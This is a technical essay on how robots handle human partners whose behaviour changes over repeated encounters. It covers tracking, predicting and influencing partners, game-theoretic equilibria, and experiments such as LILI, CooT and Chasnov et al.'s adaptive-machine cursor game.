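# Non-stationarity and co-adaptation in human-robot interaction: why agents must anticipate each other's policy updates

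## What it means for a partner to be non-stationary

A robot's human partner is non-stationary when the partner's way of behaving changes, so that the same action by the robot in the same situation draws a different response than it used to. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes an autonomous car that is learning to slow the human drivers behind it, so that it can hold them at a safe speed before a traffic jam or a construction site. When a driver first meets this car and it brakes, the driver cautiously slows too. But the driver sees no reason for the braking, and at the next meeting simply goes around the car. The same braking now fails because the driver has also learned, even though the road and the brakes are unchanged.

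A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action it might take. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, guided by a reward, a number it receives after each action. The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. It then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a) and receives a reward. The name refers to the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, earlier ones give no further information about what comes next.

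The usual aim is to maximise the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of the same reward now. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the process stops after any given step. The choice of γ matters here because a robot that gives future rewards very little weight has little reason to account for what its partner is learning.

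Ordinary reinforcement learning allows the transition probabilities and the rewards to be unknown. What it does not allow is for them to move. Now add a partner who takes an action b at the same time as the robot takes a. The transition probabilities that the robot experiences are then a blend over the partner's possible actions:

T_robot(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_partner(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Even if the physics, T on the right-hand side, is stable, T_robot changes whenever the partner's policy π_partner changes. If the partner changes because of what happened at earlier meetings, the current state is no longer enough to predict the next one, so the Markov property also fails. Suppose a driver follows nine times in ten over the first fifty meetings and one time in ten over the next fifty. A car that averages over all hundred will estimate that braking works half the time, which is wrong for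 both periods.

Albrecht and colleagues point out that an agent learning alone already faces a milder form of non-stationarity, because its estimate of an action's value depends on what it will do afterwards, which changes as it learns. When other agents are learning too, the environment also changes, and the conditions that guarantee convergence for a single learner are usually not sufficient. Existing convergence proofs cover restricted classes of games, and some hold only for two agents with two actions each.

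### Change between encounters

To make the problem tractable, Xie and colleagues divide time into repeated encounters, as when two commuters meet on the same stretch of road each morning. They assume that a short hidden description, the latent strategy zᵢ, captures the partner's policy during encounter i. "Follow the autonomous car" and "avoid it" are two values it might take. The robot never observes zᵢ and has to infer it from speeds and steering angles. Within an encounter the strategy stays constant, and both the transitions and the rewards depend on it. Between encounters it changes according to

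zᵢ₊₁ ~ f( · | zᵢ, τᵢ)

where τᵢ is the trajectory, the record of the robot's states, actions and rewards during encounter i. The function f is the strategy dynamics, the rule by which one day's strategy gives way to the next. (Their algorithm, LILI, learns an approximation of f from experience.)

Holding the strategy fixed within an encounter is a simplification, since a real driver may lose patience halfway down the road. But it makes each encounter, given zᵢ, an ordinary Markov decision process, with all the non-stationarity in f. The robot then tries to maximize the discounted sum of rewards over the whole series of encounters, which can reverse the ranking of two actions. For example, stopping suddenly slows the driver today, but over the following weeks it leads the driver to keep away.

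### Why partners change

A driver's policy can change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as when another family member takes the wheel or the same driver has slept badly. It can also change because the driver is getting better at the task, for instance at merging smoothly or judging gaps. And it can change in reaction to how the autonomous car behaved, as in the overtaking story.

Only growing skill and reaction can depend on what the robot does. Reaction does so by definition. Skill does so because people build it through practice, and the robot's actions partly determine what they practise. If a robot arm always takes the heavy end of the table, its partner gets no chance to learn to carry that end, though they may still practise elsewhere, so the dependence is partial. Replacement and drift happen regardless of what the robot did, so τᵢ drops out of the notation above and the rule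 becomes f( · | zᵢ). Xie and colleagues attribute this form to LILAC, an earlier method against which they compare their own. A worker who asks for a transfer because the robot is irritating is reacting to it, even though the change looks like a chance replacement from the robot's side.

Reinforcement learning researchers have general names for the distinction. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, sorts the causes of change into stationary, passive, active and hybrid. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts a definition in which passive non-stationarity occurs regardless of the agent's actions, while the agent may affect active non-stationarity.

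*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) gives a condition that is close to a test for whether change is passive or active. If the change is passive, a policy's expected performance next time, given its performance now, is the same whichever policy the agent actually ran in the meantime. So if two robots treat similar groups of people differently and the groups then diverge in behavior, the change is at least partly active. The paper adds that the distinction has no practical effect when the agent only needs to forecast the policy it is already running. A robot that will never behave differently can extrapolate from its own record without knowing why its partner is changing. Once it considers a new policy, it needs to know the cause, because its record comes from a partner who was responding to the old policy.

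### Co-adaptation and its many names

In co-adaptation, two agents each change their policy in response to the other. In one-way adaptation, only one agent changes, as when a speech recogniser adjusts to an accent or a worker learns the fixed rhythm of a factory arm.

Researchers use terms such as "co-adaptation" and "co-learning" inconsistently. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed peer-reviewed work published before January 2024. They found that "co-" sometimes means "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual", and that some authors treat co-learning and co-adaptation as synonyms. Of the 77 studies they tabulate, 26 concern mutual adaptation, 19 co-adaptation, 17 co-learning, 13 mutual learning and 9 co-evolution, with some overlap. One of the more careful definitions they cite, from Emma van Zoelen's work on search-and-rescue teams, treats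 co-adaptation as a stage within co-learning. The partners first adapt to the task and to each other, then sustain what works by communicating about it.

Kumar and colleagues classed 69 of 82 papers as studying two-way adaptation and 5 as one-way. They had set out to collect two-way studies, so the ratio does not show how common two-way adaptation is. They also found work labelled "mutual adaptation" that covered only one side, such as a prosthetic hand that learns to recognise its wearer's muscle signals. Fifteen of the studies had fewer than ten participants, and another 23 did not report how many they had.

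### Do people change in response to machines?

There is now good evidence for one kind of task that they do, and that the change can last. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) paid 1,155 people to solve online puzzles. Each puzzle was a network of nodes joined by links that carried gains or losses, and a player had ten moves to collect as many points as possible. Always taking the best immediate gain earned at most 2,000 points. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650. The researchers expected few people to find this route because people tend to avoid losses. A reinforcement learning program found it in about five minutes of training.

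The researchers then built 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were trained machines; the other 15 were entirely human. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from, without being told which were machines. The participant watched that player's moves, copied them, tried the same networks alone, and then recorded solutions for the next generation.

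Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the better strategy. The strategy survived in every later generation in 9 of the 15 populations with machine founders, while people in the other 6 populations learned it and then lost it. In the final generation, four generations after the machines, players in the machine-founded populations still scored about 229 points more per network than players in the human-only populations (95% confidence interval 72 to 407). Between 30 and 50 per cent of the players in each later generation of the machine-founded populations described the strategy in writing, so they were not just copying moves.

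Both groups had the same opportunities to practise, so this is a fairly clean case of people's skill depending on what a machine does. It is not a case of co-adaptation, because the machines had finished training before anyone watched them, and people saw only recordings. Nobody was reacting to how a machine had treated them, as the overtaking driver does, and there was no robot or physical task. Brinkmann and colleagues also had to tune the puzzle carefully, because in pilot versions people either found the strategy unaided or could not learn it and pass it on. The experiment cannot show how often a robot at work would have a comparable lasting effect on its partners.

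### Best responses and equilibria

Researchers use three ideas from game theory to reason about where two adapting agents might end up. The game of Chicken, in the version Albrecht and colleagues use, illustrates all three. Two vehicles are on a collision course, and each can stay on course or leave it. In the table, one vehicle is the robot and a human drives the other. The robot's payoff is listed first.

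| | Driver stays | Driver leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stays | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Robot leaves | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

An agent's best response is the policy that does best against a given policy of the other agent. If the driver stays, the robot's best response is to leave, which gets it 2 instead of 0. If the driver leaves, the robot's best response is to stay, which gets it 7 instead of 6.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria without randomness, and in each of them one vehicle stays and the other leaves. In a third equilibrium, each vehicle stays with probability one third and has an expected payoff of about 4.67. Both vehicles leaving gives the highest total payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because either vehicle could get 7 by switching to staying. The definition does not determine which equilibrium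 two learners will reach, or whether they will reach one at all.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the players have asymmetric roles. The leader chooses first, knowing that the follower will see the choice and give its best response. If the robot leads and stays, the driver leaves and the robot gets 7. If the robot leads and leaves, the driver stays and the robot gets 2, so the robot stays. If the driver leads, the payoffs swap. Commitment helps the leader here only if the follower can see it and believes it, and a leader who misjudges the follower gets 0.

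### Fictitious play

These ideas describe resting points and leave out how anyone gets there. The simplest account of a partner who learns is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. The learner counts how often the other agent has taken each action and treats those frequencies as a fixed policy:

estimated probability of action a = (times a occurred) / (total encounters so far)

It then plays a best response to the estimate, observes what happens, updates the counts and repeats. The best response considers only the next encounter.

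In rock-paper-scissors, two such learners who both open with rock will play paper three times, then scissors five times, then return to rock. The runs keep getting longer, but the overall frequencies approach one third each, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues list the general results. If the actions settle, they settle on a Nash equilibrium, and in two-player zero-sum games the frequencies always converge to an equilibrium. In other games they may not converge. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which play can cycle forever without the frequencies converging. Each learner also assumes that the other has a fixed policy, which is false when both are learning.

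Suppose the driver in the table decides using p, the share of past encounters in which the robot left. Staying is worth 7p to the driver and leaving is worth 2 + 4p, so the driver stays as long as p is above two thirds. Suppose also that the robot leaves in the first ten encounters and then starts to stay. After five more encounters the driver is indifferent. After six, p is 10/16 and the driver begins to leave, a policy change caused entirely by the robot's own actions.

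The rule is a crude model of a person because it gives an encounter from last year the same weight as yesterday's. The partner therefore becomes harder to influence as the history grows. After a hundred encounters in which the robot left, it would have to stay 51 times before the driver gave way. A common modification counts only recent actions, for instance the last ten. With that change, the driver gives way after the robot has stayed four times, however many encounters came before. If a robot assumes the right learning rule but the wrong memory length, its prediction of when the driver will change could therefore be off by dozens of encounters.

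## Tracking, predicting and influencing a partner

A robot can deal with a changing partner in three ways. It can track the partner by updating its estimate of the partner's current policy and responding to that estimate. It can predict the partner's next policy and prepare for it. It can also influence the partner by choosing its present behaviour partly to steer the partner towards a policy that suits the robot. Predicting and influencing are both forms of anticipation, because each relies on a forecast of how the partner will change.

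Latent strategies make the differences exact. Let R(π, z) be the reward the robot expects from one encounter if it follows policy π while the partner's strategy is z. At the start of encounter i, the robot chooses π as follows:

- Tracking: maximise R(π, ẑ), where ẑ is the robot's estimate of the strategy the partner has been using.
- Predicting: maximise the expected value of R(π, zᵢ), with zᵢ drawn from f( · | zᵢ₋₁, τᵢ₋₁).
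- Influencing: maximise the expected value of R(π, zᵢ) + γV(zᵢ₊₁), with zᵢ₊₁ drawn from f( · | zᵢ, τᵢ). Here V(z) is the best discounted total the robot can earn from an encounter with strategy z onwards.

When the robot only predicts its partner, the encounter τᵢ₋₁ is already over, but when it influences its partner, its choice of policy π shapes the upcoming encounter τᵢ and so affects both terms of the sum.

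A robot that tracks its partner has to recognise each of the partner's strategies and have a good response to it. To predict the partner's next strategy, it also needs the strategy dynamics f, but only for the kind of behaviour the robot itself shows. To influence the partner, it needs to predict reactions to behaviour it may never have tried, and it needs to estimate the value of later encounters. LILI, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, uses the same learned prediction to prepare for the partner's next strategy and to influence it. It influences the partner because its objective covers the whole series of encounters.

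*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts methods by how they model the other agent. Some ignore its changes, some forget old data, some respond to a preset list of models, some learn a model, and some reason about an agent that is reasoning about them. The survey also describes a policy generating function, which takes everything an agent has observed and returns a policy. Fictitious play is one example. A driver's policy can change every week while the function that generates it stays the same. Tracking the driver means estimating the current policy, but anticipating the next policy requires some knowledge of the function.

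### How a robot tracks

One common method keeps a list of partner types and a probability for each. After every observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each type's probability by how likely that type was to produce the observation, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

On its own, the rule adjusts slowly to change. Suppose that a "follower" slows down in nine encounters out of ten and a "passer" in one out of ten. Starting from even odds, ten slow-downs in a row give odds of about 3.5 billion to one that the driver is a follower. If the driver then becomes a passer, the robot needs ten passes to get back to even odds. The fixed-share rule corrects this by taking a small fraction α of the total probability after each observation and spreading it equally over all the types, which keeps any type's probability from shrinking toward zero. With α = 0.05, the estimate in this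 example favors "passer" after two passes.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) applies fixed share to Overcooked, a timed two-player cooking game. The system finds its partner types by clustering recorded play. When the researchers swapped one artificial partner for another halfway through an episode, a version without the sharing step failed to update and earned less in the second half. In a study that recruited 119 people, the full system scored higher than two other agents.

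Bayesian policy reuse pairs each partner type with a response prepared in advance. *Beyond Single Stationary Policies* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) adapts it for human partners in Overcooked. The types are routines such as "place onions in the pot" and "deliver soup", plus a catch-all category, and each has its own trained cooperative policy. During play, the agent compares the partner's most recent actions with each routine. A window of 20 actions worked best among the lengths tested. The agent combines this evidence with its belief from earlier episodes, which has a weight of ρᵗ after t steps. At ρ = 0.95, that weight is 36 per cent after 20 steps and under 1 per cent after 100. The agent then picks the policy most likely to beat the highest expected score of any single policy.

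The partners in their main test switched between routines at one of four rates, from every other episode to every 100 steps, and the method outscored three comparison agents in most cases. It also did better in most comparisons when the partners were 25 volunteers, though each volunteer played only two episodes, which left little time for their habits to change. The catch-all category mattered a great deal. In one kitchen, with low-skilled partners and three named routines, the average score was 669 with the catch-all and 40 without it. Wang, Tian and colleagues also prove that the agent settles on the best response if the partner's policy doesn't change within each stretch of play and the library covers every routine the partner might use. They acknowledge that a library is seldom that complete.

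A robot can also track its partner without defining partner types. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on games between 36 artificial partners and agents that had learned the best response to each. The network receives the last five episodes and the current situation, and outputs the action that a best-responding agent would take. Its weights stay fixed during play, so it adapts only through the changing record of recent episodes.

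In a test of how it handles change, CooT played several episodes with one partner, which was then replaced without warning. One partner lost points for standing still, another gained points for it, and a third avoided picking up dishes. Recovery meant reaching the score CooT achieves with the new partner when there has been no switch.

| Partners | Episodes to recover, first to second | Episodes to recover, second to first |
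|---|---|---|
| Active, still | 6 | 5 |
| Active, dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
| Still, dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

After a partner switch, CooT always recovered within six episodes, with a mean of 3.67. Its record holds five episodes, so the old partner disappears from it five episodes after the switch. In half of the switches, CooT recovered only when the record held little or no evidence of the old partner. In the other half, it recovered sooner, while both partners were still in the record. Lengthening the record beyond five episodes made coordination worse, which Wang, Chuang and colleagues attribute to stale history.

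In a study where 36 people played with different agents, CooT averaged 63.5 points, against 53.0 for the next best agent, and half of the participants chose it as their favourite. Each person played eight rounds in a row with each agent, so some of the teamwork may have come from people adapting to CooT.

These experiments are good evidence that machines can track a partner quickly, but they provide little evidence about partners who react. In all three switching tests, the researchers decided when the partner would change and what it would change into, regardless of what the agent did. Each new partner also followed a fixed policy or routine. A robot that drives its partners away can therefore score perfectly on such a test. Fixed partners remain common. For example, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) tests with a frozen imitation of human play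 as well as real people.

### A driver who follows or passes

A constructed example with invented numbers shows what tracking can miss. An autonomous car repeatedly meets the same driver. Its goal is to slow the driver down. Each time, the driver either follows or passes the car, and the car brakes either hard or gently.

| | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Driver follows | Car earns 10; driver passes next time | Car earns 6; driver follows next time |
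| Driver passes | Car earns 1; driver passes next time | Car earns 0; driver follows next time |

A perfect tracker would always correctly identify whether the driver is about to follow or pass. Hard braking earns the car more in both cases (10 against 6 if the driver follows, and 1 against 0 if the driver passes), so a car with this tracker would always brake hard. It would earn 10 at the first meeting and 1 at every later one, whereas a car that always brakes gently would earn 6 each time.

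Whether gentle braking is worth it depends on the discount factor γ, here applied from one encounter to the next. If the driver starts out following, three policies are worth:

- Always hard: 10 + γ/(1 − γ)
- Alternating, meaning hard when the driver follows and gentle when the driver passes: 10/(1 − γ²)
- Always gentle: 6/(1 − γ)

Take a driver who is currently passing. Braking hard for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), while braking gently to win the driver back and then alternating is worth 10γ/(1 − γ²). The two are equal when 1 + γ = 10γ, or γ = 1/9. Now take a driver who is following. Alternating and always braking gently are equal when 10 = 6(1 + γ), or γ = 2/3. So the best policy is always hard below 1/9, alternating between 1/9 and 2/3, and always gentle above 2/3. (The one remaining policy, gentle with a follower and hard with a passer, is never best from both starting points.)

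| γ | Always hard | Alternating | Always gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.05 | 10.03 | 6.32 |
| 0.5 | 11.00 | 13.33 | 12.00 |
| 0.95 | 29.00 | 102.56 | 120.00 |

If 1 − γ is the probability that the interaction stops after each meeting, γ = 2/3 means three meetings on average. Constant gentleness can therefore benefit the car even if it is likely to meet the same partner only a few times.

Prediction alone gains nothing here, because a car that foresees the driver's every change but still maximises each encounter separately will also brake hard every time. Prediction does help if the two rewards for a passing driver are swapped, so that hard braking earns 0 and gentle braking earns 1. A tracker that assumes the driver will repeat the last strategy is then sometimes wrong and averages 4.25 per encounter, while a car that predicts the driver's next strategy and responds to it averages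 5.5. A car that always brakes gently, to keep the driver following, still earns 6.

The driver in the original example is playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the car's four payoffs are ordered as in that game. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat is stationary when described in terms of past actions. The driver appears non-stationary only if the car's description of the driver's strategy omits the car's own last action.

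*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* gives a similar example without a partner. A robot can do a daily job by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both walking and running. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will have the robot run every day, because running earns more on any given day, and this makes the damage worse.

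Tracking regret, a common measure of tracking performance, misses the same problem. It compares the robot's losses with those of the best sequence of choices in hindsight, allowing a limited number of changes in the sequence. For the car, this comparison treats the driver's behaviour as fixed, with the driver following once and then passing every time. Hard braking was the best reply to both actions, so the car that always brakes hard has zero regret even though it earns 1 per encounter instead of 6. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues likewise warn that standard regret is inadequate when the other side adapts.

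### The argument for anticipating

The driver example was built so that influence would pay. The general case for building robots that anticipate their partners, and not just track them, rests on four premises:

1. The partner's next policy depends on how the robot behaves.
2. The robot can learn that dependence in time to use it.
3. Later encounters matter enough to justify what influence costs now.
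4. The robot has actions that turn the prediction into a better result.

Influencing a partner requires all four, but preparing for a predicted change in the partner requires less. For example, a robot can plan for a partner who tires every afternoon even if the robot doesn't cause the tiredness.

The first premise is open to doubt because people change for reasons of their own. If the driver in the example followed or passed at random, half the time each, hard braking would average 5.5 points and gentle braking 3, so a car that braked gently to earn the driver's trust would lose 2.5 points per encounter. Changes that look like reactions may also come from practice, as drivers get used to a simulator. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that guarded against this by having ten people practise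 until they consistently reached expert scores before they met the autonomous car in a simulator. The car was designed to slow drivers down, on the assumption that people would always respond to it in the same way. Over 12 encounters on each of three kinds of road, the drivers learned to get past it and made more progress. Another 45 people, who watched animations online and chose whether to yield or pass, passed more often by the end, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start.

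Practice at driving is therefore an unlikely explanation for the ten. But everyone faced the same car, so the study cannot separate a reaction to that car's behavior from other causes, such as growing boredom with the task. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to encounter either a car that brakes hard or one that brakes gently for a few weeks, then compare how the two groups treat the same third car.

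Learning the dependence in time is hard, partly because a robot's past behaviour limits its evidence. A car that always brakes hard has no record of what gentle braking would do. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* therefore assumes that any action likely under the new policy was also reasonably likely under the old ones. To meet this condition, the robot has to experiment, and real drivers are less predictable than the one in the example. Suppose a driver follows next time with probability 0.7 after gentle braking and 0.5 after hard braking. To detect that difference reliably (at the usual 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power), the car would need roughly 90 encounters of each kind, which would take more than eight months at one encounter per working day.

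The rule by which people change may also change during those months. The same work assumes "higher-order stationarity", meaning that things may change but the way they change is fixed. Sagheb and colleagues reject this assumption for people. They add a second hidden variable, φ, which describes how the person currently responds to the robot, and let φ change too. For example, a driver might yield to a merging car at first but speed up to block it after enough merges. In simulations with 100 encounters per simulated person, their method influenced its partners more often than one that learned strategy dynamics but treated them as fixed. However, the test suited their method because the simulated people did change their rules.

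Adding φ also moves the problem one level up, because the robot must now assume or learn the rule that governs how φ changes. No learner can cooperate with every adaptive partner, so every method has to assume that people change in some limited range of ways. LILI and its successor RILI make such assumptions when they learn from a robot's own observations. Researchers can test an assumed rule by fitting it to a person's early encounters and using it to forecast later ones, including those after the robot has changed its behaviour. The forecast should at least be more accurate than guessing that the person will do the same as last time.

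Even a correct and learnable rule is useless if the robot and its partner hardly ever meet again. This is probably the normal case on public roads, where most drivers who encounter an autonomous car will never see that car again. With γ close to zero, the car in the example should brake hard.

The best reply is that drivers may not distinguish between individual cars. If one car brakes at a driver and the driver becomes wary of every car of that model, the relevant encounters are those with the whole fleet, and the effective γ could be high. The fleet's operator then has a reason to count later encounters that would not apply to a car considered on its own. Researchers could settle how much this matters by measuring how often the same person meets the same kind of robot, and how much of an effect lasts between meetings and carries over from one robot to another. Laboratory studies that run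 dozens of encounters back to back give little information about either.

The last premise may not hold. A robot may foresee exactly what its partner will do and have no useful response. If gentle braking never won back a driver who had started passing, the car would have no use for its forecast of that driver. In other cases, the robot can find a good action without a forecast. Above γ = 2/3, the best policy in the example is always to brake gently. A designer who knows that drivers resent hard braking could write that rule in advance, and the car would need neither a model of the driver nor a prediction. This seems to me the most serious challenge to building robots that anticipate their partners, since fixed rules of ordinary courtesy may capture much of the benefit.

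Sagheb and colleagues came closest to testing this. Twenty drivers encountered each of three autonomous cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used a fixed model of the driver, another used the same model with random noise added to its actions, and the third modelled how the driver's responses would change. All three influenced drivers at first, but only the third still did at the end. Drivers also rated it the hardest to predict.

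So the car could act on its prediction, and random variation did not have the same effect. But neither of the other cars revised its model of the driver over the encounters or followed a simple courteous rule. The result favours modelling long-term change over assuming that drivers never change. To show that anticipation is worth the extra effort, an experiment would have to compare it with a fast tracker and with the best fixed policy, using the same people over the same number of encounters.

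## What people settle on when a machine adapts to them

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden ran experiments in which they kept a simple task and the goals of the person and the machine the same, and changed only how the machine adapted to the person (*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, 2023; published in *Scientific Reports*, August 2025). The machine's method of adapting largely determined where the two ended up. A machine with an accurate estimate of the person's reactions did worse than one that simply followed the person, and a machine with no model of the person did best.

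### The game

Participants saw a bar on a screen and had to keep it as small as possible by moving a cursor left and right. The cursor's position set a number h, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. The machine chose a number m, which the participant never saw. The height of the bar showed the participant's cost (its square root, so that small differences were easier to see), and the cost depended on both numbers:

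c_person = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

The machine had a cost of its own:

c_machine = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1, m = 0.7, and the machine's is zero at h = 0, m = 0. The two costs can't both be zero at once, but the objectives aren't strictly opposed.

Setting the derivative of c_person with respect to h to zero gives the person's best response to a fixed m, which is h = m/3 − 2/15. The machine's best response to a fixed h is m = h. The two lines cross at the Nash equilibrium, h = m = −0.2.

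If the machine always copies the person (m = h), the person's cost becomes (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. Two more outcomes appear when the machine adjusts its whole policy, the line that turns h into m. The costs below follow from the published functions.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
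| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Each of the three experiments had 20 new participants, who were recruited online and paid a flat two dollars for 10 to 14 minutes. In the first experiment, the program flipped left and right at random between trials so that participants couldn't just memorise a good spot.

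### A machine that follows

The first machine used gradient descent on its action. At each update it moved m in the direction that lowered its own cost:

m_new = m − α(m − h)

Each update therefore closes a fraction α of the gap between the machine's number and the person's. At 60 updates a second, halving the gap takes almost four seconds when α = 0.003 and about a tenth of a second when α = 0.1. At α = 1, the machine copies the person at once. Every participant completed 40-second trials at seven values of α, in random order.

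When the rate α was zero, people settled near −0.2, the Nash value. As α rose, they settled at higher values, reaching about 0.2, the Stackelberg value, at α = 1. In theory, this shift cuts the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's cost unchanged.

Timing made the person the leader, though nobody had assigned that role. Someone who nudges the cursor and watches the bar sees the effect of the nudge plus whatever the machine has done since. With a fast machine, the bar already includes the machine's reaction, so the person is in effect exploring the cost when m = h. With a slow one, m has barely moved, and the person finds the best response to a nearly fixed number. At any adaptation rate above zero, m would eventually reach h if the person held still, so a patient enough player could find 0.2 against a slow machine too, but people evidently judged their moves sooner than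 that.

The shift is also evidence about how people were learning. If the person had also been doing gradient descent, following the slope of the cost with m held fixed, the pair would have settled at the same point at every rate α, and only their path there could have changed. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift in simulation by having the simulated person try small moves and wait for the machine to react before judging them.

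In the zero-rate condition, the researchers fixed m at its Nash value, so the result shows only that people can find the best response to a constant. It doesn't show two learners finding a Nash equilibrium. A follow-up, described below, used a machine that adapted very slowly from a different starting point, and people still ended up close to the Nash equilibrium.

### A correct estimate that made things worse

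A machine that follows takes the person's number as given. The second machine allowed for the person's reaction. Its policy was a line, m = Lh plus a constant, with L = 1 at the start. It ran two 20-second trials with the same slope and slightly different constants, then used the median positions in the two trials to estimate how the person reacted:

estimated reaction = (h′ − h) / (m′ − m)

Economists call such a belief about another agent's reaction a conjecture. The machine computed the slope that would be best for it if the conjecture held, used that slope in the next pair of trials, and repeated the process for ten iterations.

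If the person minimises c_person against a machine with slope L, the true value of the reaction is (7L − 5)/(5L − 15). At L = 1 this is −0.2, so when m goes up by 0.1 the person moves left by 0.02. A machine facing a reaction r does best with a slope of (1 − 2r)/(1 − r), which here is 7/6. Putting the two formulas together gives

L_new = (9L + 5) / (2L + 10)

Starting from 1, the slope goes to 1.17, 1.26 and 1.30, and converges to (√41 − 1)/4, or about 1.35. At that point, each player's conjecture matches what the other does, and each player's policy is the best one given its conjecture. This is a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, an idea dating to the economist Arthur Bowley in 1924.

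The machine's estimates did not differ significantly from the theoretical reactions at any iteration. By the end, both players' slopes had moved away from their Stackelberg values and did not differ significantly from the predicted equilibrium. The actions had moved from 0.2 toward the predicted 0.276 and 0.373 but did not reach them, and they differed significantly from both the old equilibrium and the new one. Chasnov and colleagues therefore report the shift as significant for policies but not for actions.

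The shift lowered the person's cost and raised the machine's, and the first update shows why. With L = 1, the machine correctly infers from its data that the person is on the line h = 0.24 − 0.2m. If the person stayed on that line, a slope of 7/6 would reduce the machine's cost from 0.0200 to 0.0195. But that line was the person's best reply to a slope of 1. Against a slope of 7/6, the person does best at h = 0.244, which raises the machine's cost to 0.0305 and lowers the person's to 0.071. The machine then measures the new reaction correctly but again assumes that it will stay fixed. At the predicted end point, the machine's cost is 0.043, more than twice what it was when the machine copied the person.

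So this machine was still tracking, though it tracked a reaction rather than an action. Like the first machine, it responded as if what it had measured would not change.

### A machine that measures the effect of its whole policy

The third machine also ran pairs of 20-second trials, but it varied the slope L and compared its own cost in the two trials, without estimating the person's reaction. It reduced L if the larger slope gave a higher cost and raised L if it gave a lower one, which is gradient descent on the policy. The important difference from the second rule is that the person had time to adjust to each slope before the machine measured its cost, so the measurements already included the effect of the person's adaptation.

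Against a machine that plays m = Lh, the person's best choice is

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

which is zero when L = 5/11. Then m is zero as well, and the machine has its optimum. To see why the person stays there, imagine a small move to the left from h = 0. If m didn't change, the move would lower the person's cost at a rate of 2/15. But m follows the cursor down, and that raises the person's cost at a rate of L × 22/75. At L = 5/11 the gain and the loss cancel, so the person has no reason to move in either direction.

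Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower's action, as an employer does when setting a sales commission. In an ordinary Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action instead.

The method worked on human participants, who moved from near 0.2 to near 0 over ten iterations, while the machine's cost fell well below its Stackelberg value. At the end, neither player's actions differed significantly from the machine's optimum. The slope was still significantly above 5/11, but nine exact steps of the size the machine used would only have lowered it to about 0.47, so some of that gap is probably due to unfinished learning.

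The finding that the final actions were "not significantly different" from the optimum needs some caution, because the p-values were 0.06 and 0.07. The t-statistics in the preprint's supplement are also about three times the effect sizes, which fits ten participants better than the 20 reported. More data might have revealed a small distance from the optimum. Still, the actions clearly moved towards it, including in variations of the experiments. The machine reached its optimum when it started from L = 0, and it came close when the researchers placed the optimum at nine different points. All three experiments also gave similar results with cost functions of a quite different shape.

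In theory, steering leaves the person worse off (0.096) than a machine that copies would (0.080), but better off than at Nash (0.144). At each slope, the participants found roughly the best cursor position available to them, and the machine steered them by changing which position was best.

The comparison between the second and third machines is the most relevant to whether a robot should anticipate people's adaptation. An accurate model of how people react now was worse than no model, because the machine used it to choose a policy under which they would react differently. Measuring the result after people had adapted helped, but this can be slow. The 20 trials in the search could be short only because people adjusted within seconds. If a driver needs three weeks to settle into a new habit, the same 20 trials would take more than a year. Opponent shaping tries to avoid the wait by calculating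 the partner's next update in advance.

The participants were also easy to steer because they couldn't see m and had only a few minutes with the machine. A person who understood the rule could perform badly on purpose whenever L went down, so that the machine would learn that low slopes give poor results. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that each side could in principle keep reasoning one level above the other. They saw no sign of this, but that may be due more to the ten-minute task and hidden opponent than to how people generally behave.

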